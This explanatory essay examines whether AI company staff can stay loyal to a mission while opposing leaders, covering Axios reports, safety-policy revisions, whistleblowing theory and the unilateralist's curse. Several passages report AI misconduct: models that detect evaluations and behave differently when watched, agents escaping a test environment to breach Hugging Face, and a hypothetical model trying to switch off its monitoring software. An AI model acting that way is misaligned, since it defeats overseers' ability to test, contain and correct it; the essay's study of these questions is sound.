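# Loyalty to an AI company's mission and dissent from its leaders

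## What do staff and leaders of AI companies disagree about, and what is dissent?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have committed to a public purpose beyond profit, usually called the mission. Many people join these companies because they believe in the mission, and some come to think that the leadership (the chief executive and senior executives) is failing it. They may object to anything from how a model is trained to a political donation, and they express their objections in ways that range from a remark in a meeting to a public resignation.

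On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, which researchers had found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no figure for "many", so the report establishes that the worry exists inside both companies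 but not how widespread it is.

Part of the worry is about testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026), a summary of the Axios report, quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in September that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. If Selsam is right, a good test result is weak evidence that a model is safe to release, and more tests of the same sort would not settle the disagreement.

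In reply to Mills, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that Anthropic may hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was set at six weeks, but Amodei might extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The timing alone does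 not show that the staff who spoke to Axios caused the pause.

### The missions and who must serve them

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

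Two linked organisations pursue OpenAI's mission, according to its *Our structure*. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, which has no owners and whose directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose. It controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. Like Anthropic, OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's registration statement also lists the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct among those to be weighed.

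"Balance" is a loose word. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expected the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The legal duty falls on the company and its directors. An engineer owes no separate legal duty to humanity under either text, and Delaware's corporation law allows only stockholders with a minimum holding to sue over the balance. An employee who accuses the leadership of betraying the mission is therefore usually making a moral or strategic claim, which they cannot bring to court simply as an employee.

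Honest people can also disagree about what the texts require. In its charter, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and worries about a competitive race that leaves no time for safety precautions. It also says that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough. An executive who wants to train the next model and a researcher who wants to stop can both support their positions by quoting the charter accurately.

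### How the commitments have changed

OpenAI's nonprofit describes its mission in its annual tax return, which the US tax authority can use to judge whether it should keep its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording for 2016 to 2024. In the first version, OpenAI aimed to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world build safe AI. In 2018 it deleted a passage about sharing its plans and capabilities openly. In 2021 it changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. It added the word "safely" in 2022. In the 2024 return it cut the statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, which doesn't mention safety or financial return.

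Gioino (2026), writing in *Fortune*, linked the loss of the safety language to OpenAI's restructuring and reported concern that the company would give safety less weight now that investors expect a share of the profits. But the remaining sentence is older than the restructuring. It is in the charter, and OpenAI (2019) used it when announcing its first for-profit arm, adding that it would pursue the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The tax return dropped the words about how to reach the goal, but the goal itself did not change.

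OpenAI's charter also made a more specific promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The chief executive, Sam Altman, did not repeat that promise when he restated the mission in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) foresaw periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not say what conditions would trigger this. He also reserved the right to change positions as the company learns, and promised to be open about when and why it does so.

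In August 2026, OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, in response to a breach by its own agents. The agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, a considerable amount for a company short of computing power.

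Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from the company's models. Under the original version, if a model reached a set level of capability, for instance in helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place or pause development and deployment. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. This is the change at Anthropic that matters most for disputes with staff.

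Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. An executive told *TIME* more bluntly, in remarks relayed by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

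In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund took the competitive argument seriously but still saw drawbacks in dropping the commitment. They argued that without it, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks, and the world loses the signal that a real pause would have sent. They also thought Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was firmer than it was, since a footnote would have let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same thresholds without equivalent ones. However, Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and ended with a more positive one, because they thought an honest account of constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

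In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its close competitors can already show that they have catastrophic risk under control. It makes no such promise for a race against close and careless rivals, the situation the executive described to *TIME*. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, and by July it had issued three further versions. Before February, an employee who wanted Anthropic to stop could point to a public promise, though one with an escape clause, but since then that employee has mostly had to persuade the leadership that stopping is wise.

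### What the disputes are about

The broadest dispute is about the pace of development. Leaders and objectors partly agree, since Amodei and Altman have both publicly called for limits on how AI develops, and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies have signed a petition for "pacing the frontier". They disagree about what a company should do in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI, so how to build it matters as well as whether to build it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while setting limits on superintelligence. Some of the people who spoke to Mills would stop training now. Wright observes that neither company needs the government's permission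 to slow down, and that both have kept training stronger models.

Release is a separate question from training, because a company can train a model without releasing it. Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic favour reserving future frontier models for internal use. That would keep dangerous abilities away from the public, but it would also leave a few companies in control of the most powerful systems, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's stated aim of putting general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. It also wouldn't address the risk that a model escapes its developers during testing, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal.

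Military work has divided staff and leaders at Anthropic. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after it clashed with senior US officials earlier in 2026. Curi also describes quarrels at OpenAI over whether Brockman should give more money to a pro-AI political group and whether the company should resist state regulation or help write it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has "a lot of debate" internally and considers that a good thing.

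The last kind of dispute is over who owns and controls the company. In 2025 former OpenAI employees, legal experts and nonprofit representatives wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose a plan to move control of AGI from the nonprofit to a for-profit enterprise. Their letter, *OpenAI's Proposed Corporate Restructuring* (2025), also appeared as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. They argued that OpenAI is trying to build AGI "but building AGI is not its mission", and that nonprofit control keeps market forces from overwhelming the charitable purpose. Under the structure OpenAI announced that October, the foundation still appoints and can replace the directors of the business. OpenAI said it needed the change to raise capital and to attract and keep talented people.

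### Dissent, whistleblowing, voice and exit

Dissent is a member's expressed disagreement with an organisation's decisions or policies. A researcher who objects to a release plan in a meeting, in a published essay or to a reporter is dissenting, but one who doubts the plan and keeps quiet is not.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the usual terms for how customers and members respond when a firm or other organisation gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or they can use voice, an attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs". Loyalty, a member's attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and more willing to speak up if they have some hope of being heard. The scheme needs one adjustment for AI companies. Hirschman's typical firm loses quality and then customers, while a frontier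 AI company may be growing very fast even as its critics see it becoming less faithful to its mission.

Staff can dissent by leaving (exit), by speaking out (voice), or by doing both. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI over what they saw as its neglect of safety and started the competing company in 2021. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues then endorsed Coxon's concerns while keeping their jobs.

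Whistleblowing is narrower than dissent. Most researchers use Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's 1985 definition, in which present or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations that may be able to act on the disclosure. For AI companies, it makes sense to include serious danger as well as wrongdoing, since a model could do great harm before anyone has broken a rule. A whistleblower still has to disclose something, typically a fact that the recipient did not have, whereas a dissenter may only weigh the known facts differently.

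Most of the disputes described above are of that second sort, including the argument over unreleased models. Suppose a researcher and an executive have the same test results for a new model. The researcher, reasoning as Selsam does, believes the model behaved well because it detected the test, and wants to withhold it indefinitely. The executive believes six more weeks of work on safeguards will make the risk acceptable. Either could be badly wrong, and the consequences could be grave, but neither is accusing the other of a crime. The complaints Mills reports are similar. They concern whether anyone can control the models, and whether executives understand the danger and will put safety before profit. Such arguments may last because test results can be inconclusive, as when Anthropic could not tell from its biological tests whether a model was above or below the company's own threshold.

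The letter about OpenAI's restructuring is an exception. Its writers argued that taking control away from the nonprofit would violate a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in the interest of those one serves. They addressed the letter to the state officials who could enforce that duty.

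## Can an employee be loyal to the mission while opposing the leaders?

The former OpenAI employees who wrote to the attorneys general appealed to the company's mission to oppose its plan. Many executives would call that disloyal. O'Reilly's *Business Ethics* quotes James Roche, a former president of General Motors, who complained that "enemies of business now encourage an employee to be disloyal to the enterprise". In the same remark, Roche praised the loyalty and unity of the management team, as if loyalty to the managers were the same as loyalty to the enterprise.

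An employee can be loyal to the mission while opposing the leaders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on loyalty describes it as a disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, even when this requires some sacrifice, and at least not to jeopardise the interests of whatever one is loyal to. The entry also gives a precedent for separating an institution from whoever runs it. As feudal monarchy weakened, subjects of corrupt kings distinguished their loyalty to kingship from their loyalty to the king on the throne, partly to avoid charges of treason. A researcher who claims to be loyal to the charter but not to the chief executive makes much the same distinction, and may likewise be suspected of making it for convenience.

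### What staff can be loyal to

The philosopher Ronald Duska argued in 1985 that nobody can be loyal or disloyal to a company. According to EBSCO's summary, he held that loyalty needs reciprocity, which employer and employee lack because the employer is interested only in profit. John Corvino's *Loyalty in business?* (2002) reads Duska as assuming that loyalty belongs only in relationships where people must give up something of their own and expect nothing back, and that working for a company is not such a relationship. If Duska is right, whistleblowers do not betray anyone by exposing their company and do not need an excuse for doing so.

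Duska's argument fits an ordinary firm better than a frontier AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic tell recruits that they exist to benefit humanity, and some people join for that reason, so a plain exchange of labour for money doesn't describe employment there well. Duska also sets too strict a standard for loyalty. Soldiers are paid and friends expect something back over the years, yet both can be loyal. Even if Duska is right, a researcher who owes the company no loyalty may still have promised to keep its secrets, and still owes colleagues honesty. The argument could therefore show that someone who leaks a test result isn't disloyal without showing that they were right to leak it.

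Sissela Bok took the conflict more seriously. *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (Bok, 1980) describes whistleblowers as people who "sound an alarm from within" their own organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. Bok found three elements in whistleblowing: dissent, a breach of loyalty to one's own side, and an accusation against particular people. Dissent brings a duty to get the facts right, the breach of loyalty a duty to try other routes before going public, and the accusation a duty to be fair to the accused. An employee who argues against a release at a staff meeting is dissenting without accusing anyone or being disloyal, and the conflict Bok describes arises only if someone takes the dispute further.

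Others, such as Robert Larmer in 1992, have argued that even whistleblowing is "entirely compatible with employee loyalty". The usual reasoning is that a loyal employee serves the employer's good, and that stopping serious wrongdoing does this. Jukka Varelius concluded in *Is Whistle-blowing Compatible with Employee Loyalty?* (2009) that this reasoning does not remove the conflict between whistleblowing and loyalty. That seems right, because disclosure can make a company morally better but ruin it financially, and its owners could then reasonably doubt that the whistleblower was acting for their good.

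The account that best suits a company with a mission is "rational loyalty", which Vandekerckhove and Commers proposed in *Whistle Blowing and Rational Loyalty* (2004). They argued that large, decentralised organisations need both loyal staff and an established practice of whistleblowing. In their view, the two are consistent if staff are loyal to the explicit mission statement, goals, values and code of conduct, rather than to the organisation as it physically exists. Staff therefore owe no separate loyalty to whichever managers are in charge. In return, the organisation has a duty to give whistleblowing a recognised place in how it works.

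An engineer who told the board that a planned release broke the company's own safety policy would be showing rational loyalty, even if the chief executive wanted the release. The concept works well when the company's text is precise, for instance when a code of conduct forbids hiding test results and a manager hides them, but badly when the text is a phrase like "benefits all of humanity", which both sides can quote.

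Another problem is that leaders write the mission statement. OpenAI has reworded its mission several times. If loyalty means commitment to the current wording, leaders can make a critic disloyal by changing it. If it means commitment to the wording when each person joined, colleagues hired in different years owe loyalty to different missions. It is more sensible to say that employees are loyal to the purpose behind the successive versions, so a loyal employee may oppose a revision. But this loses some of the clarity that made the explicit text attractive.

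Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola also defend the duty to make room for whistleblowing. According to Jing in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, they treat whistleblowing as a way for an organisation to correct itself, so an internal investigator who reports misconduct is simply doing the job. Jing objects that this assumes the organisation is already fairly open, while some organisations depend on secrecy. Frontier AI companies fall somewhere in between, since they publish a good deal about safety but have sound reasons to keep model weights and security measures secret.

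A more basic objection, which Uys and Senekal (2008) discuss in *Morality of principle versus morality of loyalty*, is that a person can be loyal to people or groups but never to principles. On this view, the researcher who defends the mission against the leaders acts from conviction, not loyalty. That may be right, but the choice of word matters little. The researcher may also be loyal to people on both sides, as *Conflicting Loyalties Cognitive Abstraction Drives Whistleblowing Behavior Among Those Who Value Loyalty* (2025) suggests whistleblowers generally are.

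OpenAI's charter states a duty to humanity, which, taken literally, would put its researchers in nearly the same position as public servants. MacDougall argues in *Whistleblowing and the Bioethicist's Public Obligations* (2014) that the usual whistleblowing dilemma sets duties to a private employer against duties to the public, so it cannot arise for public servants, whose employer is the public. In practice, OpenAI also has investors to consider, and even public servants who care only about the public can disagree about what would help it.

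Opposing the leaders can be an act of loyalty to the mission, and for many people it probably is, though a loyal objector can still be wrong. An interviewee from the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, said that "an amazing number" of them believe in the institutions they joined. The group sees only people who come to it for help, so this is weak evidence of how common such belief is among objectors in general.

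### When going public is permitted and when it is a duty

People tend to judge public disclosure one-sidedly, seeing the whistleblower as either a traitor or a hero, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) puts it. Richard De George and Michael Davis tried to give better tests, and an invented case shows how these tests work.

Ruth is a safety researcher at a frontier AI company that plans to release a model in three weeks. In 4 of 200 test runs, the model tried to switch off the software that monitors it. Engineers retrained it and the behaviour disappeared, but in many of the new runs the model wrote that it was probably being tested. Ruth thinks there is a 3% chance that the released model will contribute to a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and she wants to delay the release by six months. The chief executive has read the same logs, puts the chance at 0.3%, and fears that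 a delay would let a less careful rival take the market. Ruth is thinking of giving the logs to a journalist.

TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out De George's guidelines, which start with the condition that the organisation "will" do serious and considerable harm through its product or policy. Ruth cannot say that, because she thinks there is a 97% chance that no disaster will happen. If "will" means "probably will", De George's conditions can never cover a small chance of catastrophe. If it means "might", the condition excludes almost nothing, because nobody can rule out serious harm from a frontier model.

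One repair is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size. Ruth's estimate then gives 300 expected deaths and the chief executive's gives 30. Both are serious, so the condition seems satisfied whoever is right. However, Ruth should compare the release with the delay, which may also harm people if the rival's model is worse, and she and the chief executive disagree about that too.

De George next requires Ruth to tell her supervisor and, if nothing happens, to take the concern higher, as far as the board if necessary. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* includes this step in its summary. Ruth has told her supervisor and the chief executive, but the board will not meet until after the release. Jones's lecture notes, *Whistleblowing*, make an exception where the employee is reasonably certain that the company will not act. A refusal from the chief executive is some evidence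 of that, but the directors have not yet heard the concern. Ruth should write to them now and ask for an answer before the release date.

If the directors also say no, De George permits her to go public. She has a duty to do so only if she has documents that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer, and good grounds for thinking that disclosure will bring about the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains that whether there is a duty depends partly on the disclosure's likely success and its effects on the whistleblower, since people need not make huge sacrifices for others. Ruth's logs prove that the model misbehaved four times but not that the retrained model is dangerous, and two impartial experts might well disagree about that. She also has no idea whether a newspaper story would delay the release, so she may go public but has no duty to.

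This result is uncomfortable because evidence about a new kind of harm is usually thinnest before the harm has happened, so De George's duty is weakest for the unprecedented disasters that worry safety researchers most. But De George offered the conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, so if Ruth's case fails one of them, she loses his support for speaking out, but it doesn't follow that she should stay quiet.

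In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argued that this standard theory fails in ordinary cases as well, citing "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule". Whistleblowers often carry heavy burdens, often fail to prevent the harm, and sometimes speak when no harm remains to prevent. His test case was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Boisjoly testified to the presidential commission after the shuttle's crew had died, so his testimony could not save them. In Davis's view, Boisjoly had to speak to avoid complicity in a wrong, the falsification of the record. A defender of De George can reply that a false record might have endangered later crews.

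On Davis's theory, Ruth has a duty to reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work, belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and believes her work will contribute to serious wrongdoing by the organisation unless she speaks out. Her beliefs must also be justified and true. She easily meets the conditions about her job, since she ran the tests, nobody forces her to work there, and the company will cite her results in its public safety report. A colleague who builds the billing system and happened to see the same logs would have no such duty.

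It is hard to say whether the release is a serious wrong. Exposing the public to a 3% chance of disaster to keep customers looks like one, but accepting a 0.3% chance to forestall a more dangerous product might be defensible. So whether there is any wrong for Ruth to be complicit in depends on the disputed probability. Waiting to see what happens would not settle the question either, since a release can turn out well or badly whether or not it was reckless.

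But suppose the company leaves the four runs out of its safety report and writes that the model never tried to evade monitoring. It is now deceiving the public, whatever the model does later, and Ruth's work makes the deception believable. If she can't get the report corrected, she has a clear duty to speak under Davis's theory. De George would still ask what harm the omission will do and whether exposing it will help. Davis's theory is more useful when a company conceals something, while De George's at least helps Ruth work out what to look for when she is worried about danger. AI staff would do well to check for a present wrong, such as a false statement or a broken promise, before they justify a disclosure by predicting harm. The Government Accountability Project similarly separates serious misconduct from "a legitimate dispute about a decision of management" in its guidance for US federal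 employees.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Davis's theory applies only to current insiders, so it oddly leaves out Edward Snowden and the tobacco executive Jeffrey Wigand, whom most people call whistleblowers. It would also leave out AI researchers who resign before they speak. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* takes a wider view of complicity, on which someone who knows that a colleague is harassing students and doesn't report it is complicit through silence alone. On that view, Ruth's colleague in billing might have a duty after all, at least to raise the matter inside the company.

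### The executives' argument from authority

Ruth's chief executive has a much better case than Roche's. Someone must decide whether to release the model, and if any of several thousand employees could overturn the decision, the company could not really decide anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that giving workers a share in management slows decisions, because many people need a hearing, and may lead investors to demand better terms if they don't control the firm. If a company believes it must stay at the frontier to influence how AI develops, these drawbacks harm its mission too. The staff also agreed to work under leaders who make such decisions. People can freely choose to let someone else make important decisions, as they do with a coach or a military commander.

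The argument is stronger because the mission is vague. No one can work out from "benefits all of humanity" whether to release a particular model in March. The chief executive may sincerely believe that releasing it will pay for safety research and give society time to adapt while models are still fairly weak. Ruth may believe just as sincerely that it will get people killed. When she says the leadership is betraying the mission, she often means the mission as she reads it. If every employee acted on a private reading, the mission would no longer unite the company.

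Leaders may also know things that Ruth does not, such as confidential warnings from a government, evidence of a rival's plans, or legal advice that they cannot circulate. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by relying on their own judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) draws on Raz to support a norm against acting alone. An executive with broader information may well meet Raz's test on the timing of a release, even if Ruth knows more about the logs.

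Accepting a decision you argued against is not cowardly. Ruth can still think the release is a mistake while helping to make it as safe as possible. She may also need the same restraint from others, because a company cannot keep a promise to stop if its staff obey only the decisions they agree with. When Amodei paused the release of Anthropic's advanced models, any engineer who thought the pause betrayed the mission had to accept it.

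All this gives Ruth strong reason to accept an honest decision that she thinks is mistaken. It gives her less reason to stop criticising it, and even less to accept a decision that the leaders reached by hiding evidence from the board. Staff who agree to work under a chief executive agree to a process, so a chief executive who bypasses the company's safety review cannot rely on that agreement. The leaders' claim to know more also needs some check, because a leader can say "you would agree if you knew what I know" about any decision. Letting one trusted colleague or director see the evidence would often be enough.

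Some philosophers reject the usual view of managers' authority. Elizabeth Anderson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, calls the usual way of governing companies an unaccountable private dictatorship, and Nien-hê Hsieh would let workers reject arbitrary orders. Authority has limits even if Anderson's view is too strong. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls leaking state secrets "political vigilantism" but thinks it can be justified when it is suitably constrained and exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about. An elected government has a stronger claim to obedience than a company does, so the case for justified disobedience should be at least as strong at a company.

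### The unilateralist's curse

Ruth has another reason to hesitate, whether or not the chief executive is wise. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take some step alone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge the step's value. A harmful step will go ahead if even one member overestimates its value, and this becomes more likely as more people are able to act. In one of their examples, only four governments were thought to know how the hydrogen bomb worked in the late 1970s, and each had kept the secret. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced together the mechanism and published it.

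Suppose that disclosing Ruth's logs would do more harm than good, and that each of n employees independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it justified. All n avoid the mistake with probability (1-p)^n, so at least one makes it with probability 1-(1-p)^n. For 100 employees who each have a 5% chance of error, this is 1-0.95^100, or about 99.4%. If everyone who judges disclosure justified goes ahead, the logs will almost certainly get out.

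In this example, the most mistaken person decides for everyone, even though nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues therefore advise people in this position to ask what they should believe if they turned out to be the only one in favour. In one version of their model, the true value of a step and each person's error both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act whenever their estimate is above zero. With two people who can each act, the best threshold rises to 0.54, and with four, to 1.

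They also suggest that people could share their evidence, or defer to a group or an appointed person while keeping their own opinion, which they call "comply in action, defy in thought". The chief executive wants something close to this from Ruth. Deferring helps even if the group lets its tallest member decide, because only one person's error then counts. In the example, this cuts the chance of a harmful disclosure from 99.4% to 5%. But the tallest person may be biased, and a chief executive may be more so. A majority vote does better, and in simulations with five people it did almost as well as perfect knowledge. The curse is therefore an argument against acting alone, and it supports deciding collectively at least as well as it supports deferring to the chief executive.

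The 99.4% figure depends heavily on employees making their judgements independently. Employees of one company read the same logs, talk to one another and often joined for similar reasons. If the 100 employees belonged to ten teams and everyone in a team always reached the same view, the chance of at least one mistaken judgement would be about 40%. If all 100 always agreed, it would be 5%. Correlation lowers the chance that anyone is mistaken, but it also makes employees more likely to be mistaken together, so 100 signatures on a letter may be much weaker evidence than 100 separate opinions. In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people in real cases are likely to have "non-independent information".

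An employee who judges that disclosure is justified may still not disclose. If only one in twenty of those who reach that judgement dares to act on it, the chance that at least one of 100 employees, deciding independently, makes a harmful disclosure drops to about 22%. The formula also covers only cases in which disclosure would be a mistake, and it doesn't show how common those cases are.

The opposite error is for everybody to stay silent when disclosure would be right. If each person who knows of a danger has an independent 5% chance of speaking, the chance that everybody stays silent is 0.6% in a group of 100 and 77% in a group of five. A company that confines knowledge of a safety problem to a small group therefore makes both justified and mistaken disclosures less likely. The assumption of independence can mislead here too. If 100 people all wait for the same respected colleague to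 speak first, and that colleague has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of silence is 95%.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss the problem using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. They answer that the vote might include outsiders affected by the decision. They also concede that deferring to the group can make things worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further and says that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else. That warning fairly applies to an executive who cites the curse to staff who already fear for their jobs.

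Executives are also subject to the curse. Any of several companies can release a dangerous kind of model, and one release is enough to cause harm. If five companies each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging such a model safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 67%. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, nineteen of twenty countries decide against cooling the planet with aerosols and the last goes ahead. Ruth's chief executive may be like that last country. But Ruth may instead be what they call a spoiler, the one pessimist who blocks something that everyone else rightly supports.

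Ruth can find out more about whether she or the chief executive is the outlier before she calls a journalist. She can show the logs to colleagues on other teams who are cleared to see them, and ask for their estimates before giving hers, so that their errors are less likely to match hers. If most of them think the risk is close to 0.3%, she has good reason to doubt her figure. If most are as alarmed as she is, she has a much stronger case to put to the board, and the chief executive has reason to reconsider his estimate.

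## What do executives and employees each stand to gain or lose?

Ruth and her chief executive may both be estimating the risk honestly, but each has a stake in the answer. The chief executive could lose revenue, investors' trust and a lead over a rival if there is a six-month delay. Ruth could lose her job, much of her savings and some of her friends if she presses for one. These stakes make some mistakes more tempting than others, though they don't make either person wrong.

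### What executives have at stake

Frontier models are expensive to train, and leaders have to commit much of the money years ahead. *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) cites a securities filing from that November, which showed that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. It also had an operating loss of $567 million. The commitments don't all come due at once, but Anthropic can hardly pay them unless it keeps growing, and much of its growth comes from new models.

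Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% over the previous quarter. If that growth continued and a six-week pause in releases delayed all of it by six weeks, revenue in the following quarter would be about 16%, or roughly $4 billion, lower than expected. A six-month delay like the one Ruth wants would leave revenue at less than half its expected level. The true losses are probably smaller, since customers would keep buying the existing models.

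An executive can resist a delay without being greedy, because a company that defaults can't do safety research or set an example for others. But the leaders chose to sign the financial commitments, so they are partly responsible if the company can't afford to wait. A researcher can fairly ask whether they allowed for a pause when they signed.

People who cared about safety at OpenAI have disagreed about whether its mission needs this much money. Some of them testified in April and May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder who accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's purpose. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, testified that donations had not been enough. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he said, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Rosie Campbell, a former safety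 employee, accepted that commercial products needed huge computing power but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Sutskever's argument works if OpenAI must build AGI itself, but the former employees who wrote to the attorneys general denied that it must.

Investors also expect influence in return for their money. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wrote in 2022 that spending so much on OpenAI without "control of destiny" made no sense. An earlier deal with Microsoft had already affected OpenAI's mission. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, put the charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to keep it. Amodei later found a provision in the contract that let Microsoft block any merger. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report this in a *New Yorker*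 investigation, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. They write that Altman denied the provision existed when Amodei confronted him, and that Altman does not remember this.

Leaders also value control for its own sake. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders did not want any one person to control AGI, and that Musk had once suggested leaving control of the company to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also said that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Former directors of OpenAI accused Altman himself of resisting their oversight. A leader who keeps control from a domineering founder or investor may well be protecting the mission, but keeping it from the board is much harder to defend that way, since the directors'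 job was to check the chief executive on the mission's behalf.

Competition gives executives a reason to hurry. Hurrying may also serve the mission, but only if their company would handle a powerful model better than its rivals would. Leaders of several companies seem to believe this about their own, and they can't all be right. The companies also compete for staff, and a researcher who thinks one has fallen behind may leave for another that hasn't.

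An AI company can gain or lose money and influence through its relations with government. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, lists a dispute from January 2026 in which the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract. A senior defence official warned of a "supply chain risk". The contract was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in a single later quarter, but such a warning can deter other customers, and a company on bad terms with officials may lose influence over how they regulate AI. An executive could sincerely want to compromise to keep that influence. Governments can also provide funding. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a vast AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public funding to keep up, but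 he never supplied the evidence he had promised. Altman does not recall describing China's efforts in quite that way.

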